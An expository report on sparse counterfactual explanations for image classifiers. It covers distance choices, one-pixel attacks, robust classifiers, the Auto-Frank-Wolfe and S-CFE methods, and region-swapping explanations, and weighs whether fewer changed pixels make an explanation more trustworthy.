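# Sparse counterfactual explanations for image classifiers, and whether fewer changed pixels make them more trustworthy

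## What is a sparse counterfactual explanation, and what would make one trustworthy?

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an edited copy of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class than the original. Comparing the two shows one change that is enough to alter the decision. *FiRe* (2026) contrasts this with a saliency map, which marks the regions associated with a prediction but doesn't show what would have to change for the classifier to predict something else.

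In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) altered a photograph of a cougar until a classifier labelled it a cheetah. The classifier had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The altered picture is the counterfactual image, and "cheetah" is the target class. Cheetahs have spotted coats and cougars don't, so a person would expect the edit to change the coat. If it changes the background, either the classifier uses the background or the edit includes changes that didn't affect the decision, and the picture alone isn't enough to tell which. Boreiko and colleagues made the edit with two methods. An older one altered pixels all over the photograph, while their own kept most of the change on the animal. The result of their method is called a sparse counterfactual, and the hope is that a small,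 local edit shows more clearly what the decision depended on.

### The objective

The general recipe comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had loans and exam scores in mind more than photographs. Their model explanation tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such statements automatically, they solve

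$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the edited input, $f(x')$ is the classifier's output for the edited input, and $y'$ is the desired output. The squared term is the classification loss, which shrinks to zero as $f(x')$ approaches $y'$. The term $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the edited input and the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss relative to that distance. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Unlike in training, the classifier's weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

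Work on images usually puts the weight on the other term. Boreiko and colleagues write the objective as

$$\arg\min_{x} \; L(k, f(x)) + \lambda\, d(x_0, x),$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $k$ is the target class and $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $k$. The trade-off is the same, but a large $\lambda$ now means a timid edit, where in the 2017 version it meant an insistent one. Since a value of $\lambda$ has no obvious meaning, they go on to fix a maximum distance, or budget, and look for the most cheetah-like image within it.

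The choice of $d$ affects how many variables change and whether the result is realistic. Squared differences favour many small changes spread over all the variables. Absolute differences tend to leave most variables unchanged, so Wachter and colleagues recommended them, with each variable scaled by its typical spread in the data. In their test on a dataset of law students, a search with unscaled squared differences proposed a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student, which satisfied the objective but is impossible.

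### What people ask of a counterfactual, and why they wanted it sparse

Failures of this kind led researchers to add requirements. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers that propose algorithms and set out the usual ones:

- Validity: the edited input really does land in the target class. Over many attempts this gives the flip rate, the share of edits that change the decision as intended.
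- Sparsity: the edit changes few features.
- Realism: the edited input resembles the data on which the classifier was trained. Later sections take up how to measure this for images.
- Actionability: the edit leaves alone what nobody can change, such as an applicant's country of origin.
- Causality: the edit respects known dependencies between features. An applicant who gains a degree must also grow older.

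Several of these become extra penalty terms in the objective, so they trade off against one another and against the distance. The list also fits loan decisions better than photographs. No one can turn a cougar into a cheetah, and mostly it is developers looking for faults in the classifier who can act on an explanation of an image. Boreiko and colleagues therefore aim for validity, sparsity and realism and leave out the other two.

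Sparsity and closeness are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) lists them separately and measures sparsity by counting the features that differ, regardless of how much. By that count, an edit that brightens every pixel imperceptibly is not sparse, even though the result is close to the original. An edit that only turns one black pixel white is as sparse as possible, however large the change to that pixel.

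There are two main arguments for sparsity. First, people can take in a short list of changes, and Verma and colleagues cite the view that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Second, fewer changes leave fewer possible causes for the classifier's new prediction. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a jay that a recent method had edited until the classifier predicted a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes might have caused the new prediction, so viewers can pick whichever fits what they already believed.

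The argument from causes is good, but it requires every change in the explanation to affect the model's decision, and a small edit doesn't guarantee that. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two alternatives offered to a rejected loan applicant, identical except that one also changes her gender. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who receives the version that changes it will take gender for a cause. A single superfluous change is enough to mislead her, and even a short list of changes can contain one.

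The argument that sparse explanations are easier to understand has a different weakness. It was developed for tabular data, where each feature has a name and readers can easily follow a change to three of them. Individual pixels don't have meanings like this. Two hundred changed pixels may be a tiny fraction of a photograph, but a viewer may still learn nothing from them unless they form something recognizable, such as a spot or a beak.

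### Few pixels, few regions, few concepts

For that reason "sparse" has come to mean several things in work on images, and a method can achieve one without the others.

Pixel sparsity means the edit is concentrated on a few pixels or confined to a small part of the image. In one example, the changes to a picture of a cougar are mostly on the animal.

Region sparsity counts the patches that change. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with photographs of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant. They divide the classifier's internal representation of each photograph into a grid of cells, then search for the fewest cells that change the predicted species when copied from the cormorant into the auklet. In their leading example, the search selects the beak. Everything inside a copied cell may change at once, so a single region can change in both colour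 and shape.

Concept sparsity means that the edit changes few meaningful attributes, however many pixels each one covers. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, consider a portrait that a classifier places almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that changes the classification might be a faint change to scattered, unrelated pixels. They would rather change the mouth clearly and leave the rest of the face alone, even though that edit is larger. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build concept sparsity into the image generator, so that a user can switch named concepts on and off.

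An edit can be sparse in concepts without being sparse in pixels. For example, darkening someone's hair in a portrait changes one concept but a large share of the pixels.

### Some basic concepts

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no relevant change, yet the classifier changes its decision. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so shifts too small to see add up to a large effect.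 Researchers still dispute whether this is the whole explanation.

This difficulty is acute for counterfactual explanations because the objective given above tends to return such adversarial images when applied to an ordinary image classifier. Wachter and colleagues saw this and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent but differ in meaning, since people can tell each other about a change in income but not about a change in a vector of pixel values. Freiesleben argues that they are not equivalent, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but one could still search for the nearest image to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9. Freiesleben's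 distinction seems right as a definition, but it does not help someone who runs the search on a real classifier and gets back a picture that looks like the original.

A robust classifier is trained to keep its decision under small worst-case changes to the image. The standard method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. An edit that changes the class then has to be visible. In comparisons by Boreiko and colleagues, edits made for an ordinary classifier reached high confidence in the target class without adding any recognisable feature of that class, while edits made for robust classifiers did add such features. However, robust classifiers were less accurate on unaltered photographs, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary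 ones of the same architecture.

Robust classifiers also categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched individual people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be near half because each choice could match only one of the two classifiers. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were deliberately hard, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, a visible and sensible-looking edit does not prove that the classifier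 used the feature a person sees in it.

A diffusion model offers another way to keep edits meaningful. It is an image generator trained to remove varying amounts of noise from photographs, so it can start from pure noise and produce a realistic new image step by step. A classifier can steer this process by nudging the image at each step in the direction that makes the target class more probable. The generator pulls the result towards realistic images while the classifier pulls it towards "cheetah". This makes the edits presentable even when the classifier is not robust, but it also brings a second model, with its own biases, into the explanation.

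Inpainting means filling in a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The user supplies a mask that marks which pixels may change. Sobieski and colleagues write this mask as $R$, which equals 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside it. The counterfactual image $x$ must satisfy $(1-R)\odot x = (1-R)\odot x^*$, where $x^*$ is the original and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Any change in the classifier's decision must therefore come from inside the region, but we still don't know which property of the new content caused it.

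A spurious feature appears alongside a class in the training images but isn't part of it. Verma and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow behind it, as there had been behind the wolves it had seen. Boreiko and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers had learned to associate watermarks with Granny Smith apples. Larger and newer models have the same weakness. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, relied partly on rail tracks and graffiti to choose between "freight car" and "passenger car".

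### What "trustworthy" could mean

A counterfactual explanation is faithful if it shows what the classifier's decision depends on. Running the classifier on the edited image shows whether the edit flips the decision, but a flip alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues point out that, even among realistic images, a minimal edit may exploit a local irregularity that is not typical of how the classifier behaves elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues noted, in connection with discrimination, that a nearest counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show whether race mattered.

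A faithful explanation can still mislead people who misread it. Testing for this requires giving people a task with right answers, such as predicting what the classifier will do with a new image. Asking them whether an edit looks convincing doesn't show whether they have understood it. Automatic scores are also a poor substitute, at least for attribution maps, a related technique that rates each pixel's importance. Bender, Kunz and colleagues cite user studies in which these maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than similar training images did, and in which automatic scores barely predicted how useful the maps were.

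The most practical test is whether counterfactuals help people find and repair a fault. A developer who spots the watermark can retrain the classifier on edited images that break the link between watermark and apple. This report measures the gain, which is the share of a classifier's test errors that disappears after such retraining. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, so the gain is 20%.

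A counterfactual can be faithful to the classifier, understandable to people or useful for fixing the classifier without being all three. An adversarial example reveals a real sensitivity of the classifier, but no one can interpret it. A diffusion model may produce a cheetah that everyone understands, though most of the image comes from the generator and is irrelevant to the decision. Retraining with counterfactual images might remove a fault that no person could have identified from them. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues prefer an ugly counterfactual that correctly reveals the features in use to a handsome one that does not.

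## What happens when a method may change only a few pixels?

An edit has to change at least one pixel, and on an ordinary classifier one is sometimes enough. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to fool classifiers, and explanation was not their aim. Still, the problem they solved is the search for a counterfactual image with the greatest possible pixel sparsity:

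$$\max_{\delta}\; p(k\mid x_0+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_0\le 1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the original image $x_0$, $p(k\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the target class $k$, and $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of changed pixels. The one changed pixel may take any colour.

The search uses differential evolution, a form of trial and error. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In every round it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if the classifier gives the resulting image a higher probability of belonging to the target class. The search runs for at most 100 rounds. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works even when the classifier's weights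 are secret.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and three networks designed in the first half of the 2010s. Su and colleagues ran the attack on the original test images and on a noisier version from the competition site Kaggle. The flip rates were as follows.

| Images and aim | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
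| Noisy, one chosen class | 19.8% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| Noisy, any other class | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Original, one chosen class | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Original, any other class | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The attack became famous for success rates near 70%, but those rates come from noisy images, some of which the networks had misclassified to begin with. A counterfactual explanation needs a chosen target class, and changing one pixel in a clean image produced the chosen class in about one attempt in twenty. The search on clean images also used fewer candidates and rounds, which may explain part of the drop. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the rate for a chosen class on the noisy images from 19.8% to 40.6% on the all-convolutional network. On ImageNet, changing one pixel out of 51,529 altered the decision of AlexNet, an early deep network, for 16% of 150 photographs. These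 results are too old to be much of a guide to current classifiers.

### Why a single pixel explains nothing

Su and colleagues could make a classifier assign a photograph of a dog to any of the other nine classes, from airplane to truck, by changing one pixel. The classifier's confidence was almost 100% every time. A person still sees a dog with a coloured dot in all nine edited images, and the dot in the "ship" image does not look like part of a ship.

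*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) requires that the changes in a counterfactual not be too subtle. One-pixel edits meet this requirement, since they moved the pixel's colour values by about half their full range on average. But people who see the changed pixel can still have no idea why it changes the classification.

When changing one pixel fools a classifier, the pixel's rough location matters, but often its exact position does not. Vargas and Su (2019) tested this in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* by taking successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images and applying the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. The attack still worked in 33.1% of cases on LeNet, a small network, and in 31.3% on ResNet, a much deeper one. At a random position, it worked in only 4.9% and 3.1%. Vargas and Su conclude that the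 weak point is a receptive field, the small patch of the image that a unit in the network reads. That is useful to someone who studies networks, but it took a second experiment to find out, and the edited image alone might suggest that the classifier depends on that particular pixel.

One-pixel edits also complicate the earlier explanation of adversarial examples, in which tiny shifts to thousands of values add up. A one-pixel attack doesn't rely on this accumulation, and Su and colleagues suggest that accumulation may not be needed to explain why classifiers are so sensitive. But their attack changes the pixel's value by a very large amount, so the two kinds of attack may exploit different weaknesses.

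Counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks can use the same mathematics. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be. Freiesleben reports Browne and Swift's argument that a badly chosen distance measure may favour less relevant counterfactuals, but that these are still potential explanations. If so, a method can find more relevant ones by measuring the change differently or by starting from a classifier that doesn't respond to meaningless changes, and Boreiko and colleagues did both.

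### A distance budget and a robust classifier

Written out, their search within a fixed budget is

$$\max_{x}\; \log p(k\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon,\;\; x\in[0,1]^d.$$

The image consists of $d$ colour values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. The number $\epsilon$ is the budget. The distance is

$$\|x-x_0\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-x_{0,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the choice of $p$ gives the $l_1$, $l_{1.5}$ or $l_2$ distance.

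Boreiko and colleagues use the whole budget for changing the image if doing so raises the confidence in the target class, whereas a search for the nearest image with a different label stops as soon as the target class is narrowly ahead. The amount of change therefore depends on the budget. In one example, the classifier misclassified a photograph of a coral reef as a Gila monster, and they edited the photograph towards "valley". The confidence in "valley" was 79% with a budget of 50, 94% with 75 and 98% with 100, and the changes became more pronounced as the budget grew. They think the best display would let users vary the budget and watch the picture change. Some changes can't be made with any modest budget. For example, turning a paddle into a bearskin hat failed with all three distance measures.

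A larger budget does not help if the classifier responds to meaningless patterns. Boreiko and colleagues compared classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images still labelled correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change found within a given distance. An ordinary ResNet50, a widely used network with 50 layers, labelled 76.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and 0.0% after attacks within an $l_2$ distance of 2. A ResNet50 with adversarial training scored 57.9% and 45.7%. They then trained this robust network for three more rounds against attacks measured by other distances, which barely changed its accuracy on unaltered photographs (57.5%) but raised its robust accuracy against $l_1$ attacks from 13.0% to 25.5%. As described earlier, only the two robust networks required visible features of the target class, and the one with extra training gave better-looking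 images.

The $l_2$ budget for explanations on ImageNet was 12, six times the distance used in the attack test. An explanation therefore takes the image well beyond the range in which the robust classifier's decision is supposed to stay the same, and in which there should be no counterfactuals.

Not every kind of robustness helps. On CIFAR-10, Boreiko and colleagues edited an image of a car so that each of seven classifiers would label it a truck. One classifier without adversarial robustness went from 1% to 100% confidence in "truck", although the edit contained no recognisable truck feature. Another, trained with added random noise, withstood many attacks, but the edits made for it were small and showed few features of the target class. A third, trained to resist changes that are small by a measure of perceived similarity, gave images with strong artefacts. In a separate comparison, they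 found that adversarial training with a very small radius (0.1) wasn't enough, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and artefacts increased again at 1.0. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on training details that have little to do with the user's question.

### What the distance does to an edit

Budgets for different distances aren't in the same units. Boreiko and colleagues used 400 for $l_1$, 50 for $l_{1.5}$ and 12 for $l_2$ on ImageNet. An edit can use up each budget by pushing a few colour values from one end of their range to the other, or by shifting every value slightly. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, arithmetic gives the limits below.

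| Distance | Budget | Number of values that can move across the full range | Uniform shift of all values, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 400 | 400 | 0.7 |
| $l_{1.5}$ | 50 | about 350 | 4.5 |
| $l_2$ | 12 | 144 | 7.9 |

The $l_2$ budget allows a faint change across the whole photograph, which the $l_1$ budget almost rules out. The $l_{1.5}$ budget allows nearly as many extreme pixel changes as $l_1$, but any change across the whole photograph must be much fainter than under $l_2$.

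How the search actually divides the budget depends on the gradient. The gradient $w$ has one entry per colour value, which says how fast the log-probability of the target class rises as that value increases. Suppose for a moment that the classifier is linear, so that a change $\delta$ raises the log-probability by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and ignore the limits of 0 and 1. For $p$ above 1, the best change within the budget satisfies

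$$|w_i| = \mu\,p\,|\delta_i|^{p-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\delta_i|\propto |w_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the change use up the budget exactly. The left-hand equation balances benefit against cost. The benefit of moving value $i$ a little further is $|w_i|$, and the cost is the amount of budget that the move consumes. With $l_2$ the cost rises in proportion to how far the value has already moved, so it soon pays to move other values as well. With $l_{1.5}$ it rises only with the square root of that distance. With $l_1$ the cost is constant, and the whole budget goes to the value with the largest gradient.

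Take three pixels, treated as having one value each, with gradients 4, 2 and 1:

| Distance | Exponent $1/(p-1)$ | Ratio of the changes | Share of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ | 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| $l_{1.5}$ | 2 | 16 : 4 : 1 | 76%, 19%, 5% |
| $l_1$ | no finite value | 1 : 0 : 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Under the $l_{1.5}$ distance, the ratio between two pixels' changes is the square of the ratio between their gradients. This concentrates the change on the most influential pixels, but the third pixel still changes. The $l_{1.5}$ step alters every pixel at least slightly, except those whose gradient is exactly zero or that are already at the end of their range, so the edit is not sparse by a strict count of changed pixels.

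In practice the difference can be negligible. With $l_{1.5}$, a value whose gradient is one thirtieth of the largest moves 1/900 as far as the most influential value. Even if the most influential value crosses the full range of 255 levels, the weaker one moves by only 0.28 of a level, and rounding the image to whole levels removes that change. With $l_2$ it would move by 8.5 levels. "Sparse" in the title of the 2022 paper is best read loosely, to mean that most of the change falls on a small part of the image.

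The limits on colour values matter most for $l_1$. Since no value can move by more than 1, a budget of 400 must be spread over at least 400 values. The best $l_1$ step pushes the most influential value to the end of its range, then the next, and so on until the budget is used up. This fits the pictures that Boreiko and colleagues obtained when they edited a misclassified photograph towards the correct class, "dung beetle". The $l_1$ version contained single pixels in extreme, unnatural colours, the $l_2$ version changed the background, and the $l_{1.5}$ version kept mostly to the beetle.

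They also measured where the changes fell, using 2,048 ImageNet photographs that each had a single, outlined object. In their illustrated example, the edits are meant to turn a Samoyed into a Pomeranian. With $l_1$, the changes were on average 0.04 pixels from the dog, and the classifier's confidence in "Pomeranian" was 33%. The figures were 2.85 pixels and 94% for $l_{1.5}$, and 77.82 pixels and 99% for $l_2$. The $l_1$ edit therefore stayed on the dog but didn't produce a convincing Pomeranian.

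The example overstates the advantage of $l_{1.5}$. Over all the photographs, the average distance for $l_2$ was 14.38 pixels, far below the 77.82 in the example, and 57% of the $l_2$ change fell on the object. Another measure takes the pixels that account for 95% of the change and divides their overlap with the object by the total area that the two cover. On this measure, $l_1$ scored 0.05, $l_{1.5}$ 0.38 and $l_2$ 0.35. $l_1$ does worst because it changes so little of the object, while $l_{1.5}$ is only slightly ahead of $l_2$. The $l_{1.5}$ distance also did best on the realism scores and, in most respects, in a small user study, both of which later sections examine.

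### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

Finding the best edit for a real classifier is harder than in the linear example because the gradient changes as the image changes. Attacks usually use projected gradient ascent, which moves the image a little along the gradient at each step. If the result exceeds the budget, the method projects it, replacing it with the nearest image within the budget. A simple formula gives that image for $l_2$, and there is an efficient procedure for $l_1$. Boreiko and colleagues had no efficient way to compute it for $l_{1.5}$, and the search would need it at every step.

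They therefore adapted the older Frank-Wolfe method, which never leaves the permitted set and so never has to project. This set, $\mathcal{F}$, contains all images within the budget whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. Auto-Frank-Wolfe repeats four steps.

1. Compute the gradient $w^t$ of the log-probability of the target class at the current image $x^t$.
2. Solve the linear subproblem: find the image $s^t$ in $\mathcal{F}$ for which $\sum_i w_i^t s_i^t$ is largest. This would be the best edit if the classifier were linear.
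3. Mix the two images: $x^{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)\,x^t+\eta_t\,s^t$, with $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. This weighted average is a convex combination. The set $\mathcal{F}$ has no dents, so every such mixture of two permitted images is itself permitted.
4. Reduce the step size $\eta_t$ and start again.

The step size is $\eta_t=M/(2+\sqrt{t})$, where $M$ begins at 2. The first step therefore goes all the way to $s^0$, and later ones go a shrinking part of the way. To adapt the step size, the method reduces $M$ by a quarter whenever progress tests borrowed from an existing attack indicate that smaller steps are needed. The paper's appendix gives the formula as $M/\sqrt{t+2}$, but with $M=2$ and $t=0$ that is about 1.41, which is outside the permitted range, so the version in the main text is safer to implement. For each explanation, the researchers ran 75 steps from each of five random starting points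 and kept the image with the highest target probability.

The second step also has to respect the limits of 0 and 1. Earlier attacks solved the subproblem for the distance budget alone and then cut off any value outside the range, which wastes part of the budget. Boreiko and colleagues proved that the exact solution has a simple form. If $r_i$ is the distance that value $i$ can still move in the desired direction before it reaches 0 or 1, its change from the original has size

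$$|\delta_i|=\min\Big\{r_i,\;\Big(\frac{|w_i|}{p\mu}\Big)^{1/(p-1)}\Big\}.$$

This is the earlier rule with a cap. Capping some values frees budget for the rest, so $\mu$ must also change. Finding the right $\mu$ takes little more than sorting $d$ numbers.

In the three-pixel example, suppose the budget allows $l_{1.5}$ changes of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05, but the first pixel can move by only 0.40. Cutting off the first change leaves 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. The exact solution also changes the first pixel by 0.40, but raises the other two changes to about 0.63 and 0.16, assuming those pixels have room. With gradients of 4, 2 and 1, the expected rise in log-probability is 2.05 with cutting off and about 3.02 with the exact solution. On real classifiers, the exact solution was consistently but only slightly better.

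The ratio 16:4:1 describes one solution of the subproblem. The finished edit is a weighted average of many solutions, each computed from a different gradient, so it can be less concentrated than any single solution.

Auto-Frank-Wolfe gave better results at 75 steps than versions whose step sizes need tuning by hand, and the second-best results at 25 and 125 steps. Over 10,000 edits per dataset, it also reached nearly the same confidence as projected gradient ascent when both used the $l_2$ distance. If $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$ edits look different, the cause is therefore probably the distance and not the change of algorithm.

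### An exact cap on the number of pixels

The $l_{1.5}$ distance makes most changes small without removing them. Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, return to counting, and add a term for closeness to the data so that the result isn't simply an adversarial example. In the notation used here, their version with an exact cap solves

$$\min_{x}\;\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\gamma\,\ell(x,k)-\tau\,\hat q(x\mid k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_0\|_0\le m,$$

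with every feature inside its permitted range. The first term keeps the edit close to the original. The loss $\ell(x,k)$ measures how far the target class trails the leading class and is zero once the target leads. The term $\hat q(x\mid k)$ estimates how common inputs like $x$ are among examples of the target class. The weights $\gamma$ and $\tau$ set the importance of these two terms, and $m$ is the largest number of features that may change.

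The cap makes the problem combinatorial, unlike the distances of Boreiko and colleagues, because in principle one would have to try every set of $m$ pixels. Sadiku and colleagues use an accelerated proximal gradient method, which alternates between two steps. The first follows the gradient of the three smooth terms and ignores the cap. The second moves to the nearest point that satisfies the cap and the range limits, by keeping the $m$ most important changes and restoring every other feature to its original value. If the first step produces changes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and $m=1$, the second reduces them to 0.4, 0 and 0. To accelerate the search, the method carries each move a little further in the direction of the last one. Under mild conditions it settles at a point from which it can make no more local progress, but this may not be the best edit overall.

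Their image experiments use only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. In one illustration, the goal is to turn a 9 into a 4. Requiring only sparsity gives changes that resemble an adversarial attack, requiring only closeness to the data gives unrealistic digits, and requiring both gives simple, plausible changes. The table shows averages for 1,000 test digits. The outlier score compares how isolated the edited digit is with how isolated its neighbours in the dataset are. A score near 1 is normal, and an image scoring above 1.5 counts as an outlier. The "half-power" penalty lies between an exact count and $l_1$.

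| Closeness to the data | Sparsity | Pixels changed | Flip rate | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Cap of 25 | 25 | 99.1% | 1.21 |
| Gaussian mixture | Half-power penalty | 77.4 | 98.4% | 1.34 |
| Gaussian mixture | $l_1$ penalty | 115 | 99.3% | 1.47 |
| Nearest neighbours | Cap of 25 | 25 | 99.8% | 1.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | Half-power penalty | 80.9 | 99.9% | 1.20 |
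| Nearest neighbours (earlier method) | $l_1$ penalty | 118 | 99.3% | 1.32 |

The experiment set a limit of 25 pixels, about 3% of the image, which was enough to flip nearly every digit while keeping the result reasonably normal. The $l_1$ penalty changed more than four times as many pixels for about the same flip rate. But fewer changes did not always mean a more normal digit. The capped edits had the best outlier score with the Gaussian mixture, while edits of about 81 pixels had the best score with nearest neighbours.

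Sadiku and colleagues got these results without adversarial training. They relied on the closeness term, where Boreiko and colleagues relied on a robust classifier. A closeness term is easier to build for digits than for photographs, because handwritten digits are small, centred and fairly alike, so a simple statistical model can recognise an unusual one. The MNIST results are no evidence that a Gaussian mixture could do the same for ImageNet images, with their 150,528 colour values and variety of scenes.

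Another response is to make the count itself less blind. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, object that a count limits how many pixels change but not whether the changes belong together, so it may select isolated pixels that look implausible. Their penalty considers pairs of changed pixels. For pixels at a distance of $D$ from each other, the weight of the pair is

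$$W=1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{D^2}{2\zeta^2}\Big),\qquad \zeta=2.$$

The weight is 0.12 for two adjacent pixels and 0.96, close to its maximum of 1, for two pixels at a distance of five. Changing a compact patch therefore results in a much smaller penalty than changing the same number of scattered pixels. A second version reduces the penalty for changes near the outlines of objects, on the grounds that people notice edges and edges define shapes.

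Both versions should make edits easier to read, but they build in an assumption about where a good explanation lies. If a classifier relies on the colour of a smooth surface, the edge-based penalty makes the search less likely to reveal it. A compact edit also isn't necessarily meaningful, since an adversarial pattern could be compact.

Researchers in medical imaging are still interested in the smallest possible edit. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the pixels of a scan as independent causes of the classification and looks for an approximately minimal counterfactual, with as few pixels and as small a change as possible. In its example, a classifier has missed a tumour in a brain scan. The edit shows a minimal change that would have led to the answer "tumour", and a clinician can compare it with a tumour outlined by a human expert. A few changed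 pixels may be informative here even if they form no recognisable shape, because their location in the scan is meaningful, which it usually isn't in a photograph of a dog.

### Robust classifiers in place of ordinary ones

The main attraction of Boreiko and colleagues' method is that it doesn't use an image generator, so whatever appears in the edit is there because it raised the classifier's confidence. *FiRe* still describes the method as a way to obtain localised edits without a generative process. But the method produces meaningful edits only for robust classifiers. A hospital or company that uses an ordinary ResNet50 can't get a meaningful edit for it this way, only for a robust ResNet50, which is a different model.

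On the same photographs, the ordinary network was right 76.0% of the time and the robust one 57.5%, so for at least 18.5% of the photographs the ordinary network was right and the robust one was wrong. For those photographs, there is no shared decision to explain. Even when the two networks give the same answer, they may do so for different reasons, because adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns that the ordinary network may be using. An edit that leaves out these patterns is easier to understand, but it gives a misleading picture of the ordinary network.

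The results can still be useful as hypotheses about ordinary classifiers. When edits for the robust network suggested that it associated watermarks with apples, Boreiko and colleagues added a watermark to test photographs and found a similar effect in ordinary networks. The test required a feature that a person could recognise, name and add to other photographs, but no counterfactual images for the ordinary networks.

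## How do methods find the fewest regions to swap or remove?

Boreiko and colleagues needed a robust classifier because a search that can set every pixel freely tends to produce an adversarial pattern. Methods that count regions restrict the search to copying content from another photograph or blanking out existing content, and they look for the fewest regions that change the decision. This restriction lets them explain an ordinary classifier, including one that a hospital or company already uses.

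### Swapping cells between two photographs

Goyal and colleagues start with the original image and a donor, a second photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They cut the network in two. The first part turns a photograph into a grid of cells, with a list of numbers for each cell, and the second part turns the grid into class probabilities. Let $Z_0$ be the grid of the original and $Z_1$ the grid of the donor. A swap overwrites one cell of $Z_0$ with one cell of $Z_1$, so the edited grid is

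$$Z=(1-a)\circ Z_0+a\circ PZ_1.$$

The vector $a$ has one entry per cell, 1 for an overwritten cell and 0 for an untouched one, and $\circ$ multiplies all the numbers in a cell by that cell's entry. The matrix $P$ rearranges the donor's cells, so that a cell from any position can go to any other. With $k$ as the target class, the search should solve

$$\min_{a,P}\;\sum_i a_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(k\mid Z)>p(j\mid Z)\;\text{ for every other class } j.$$

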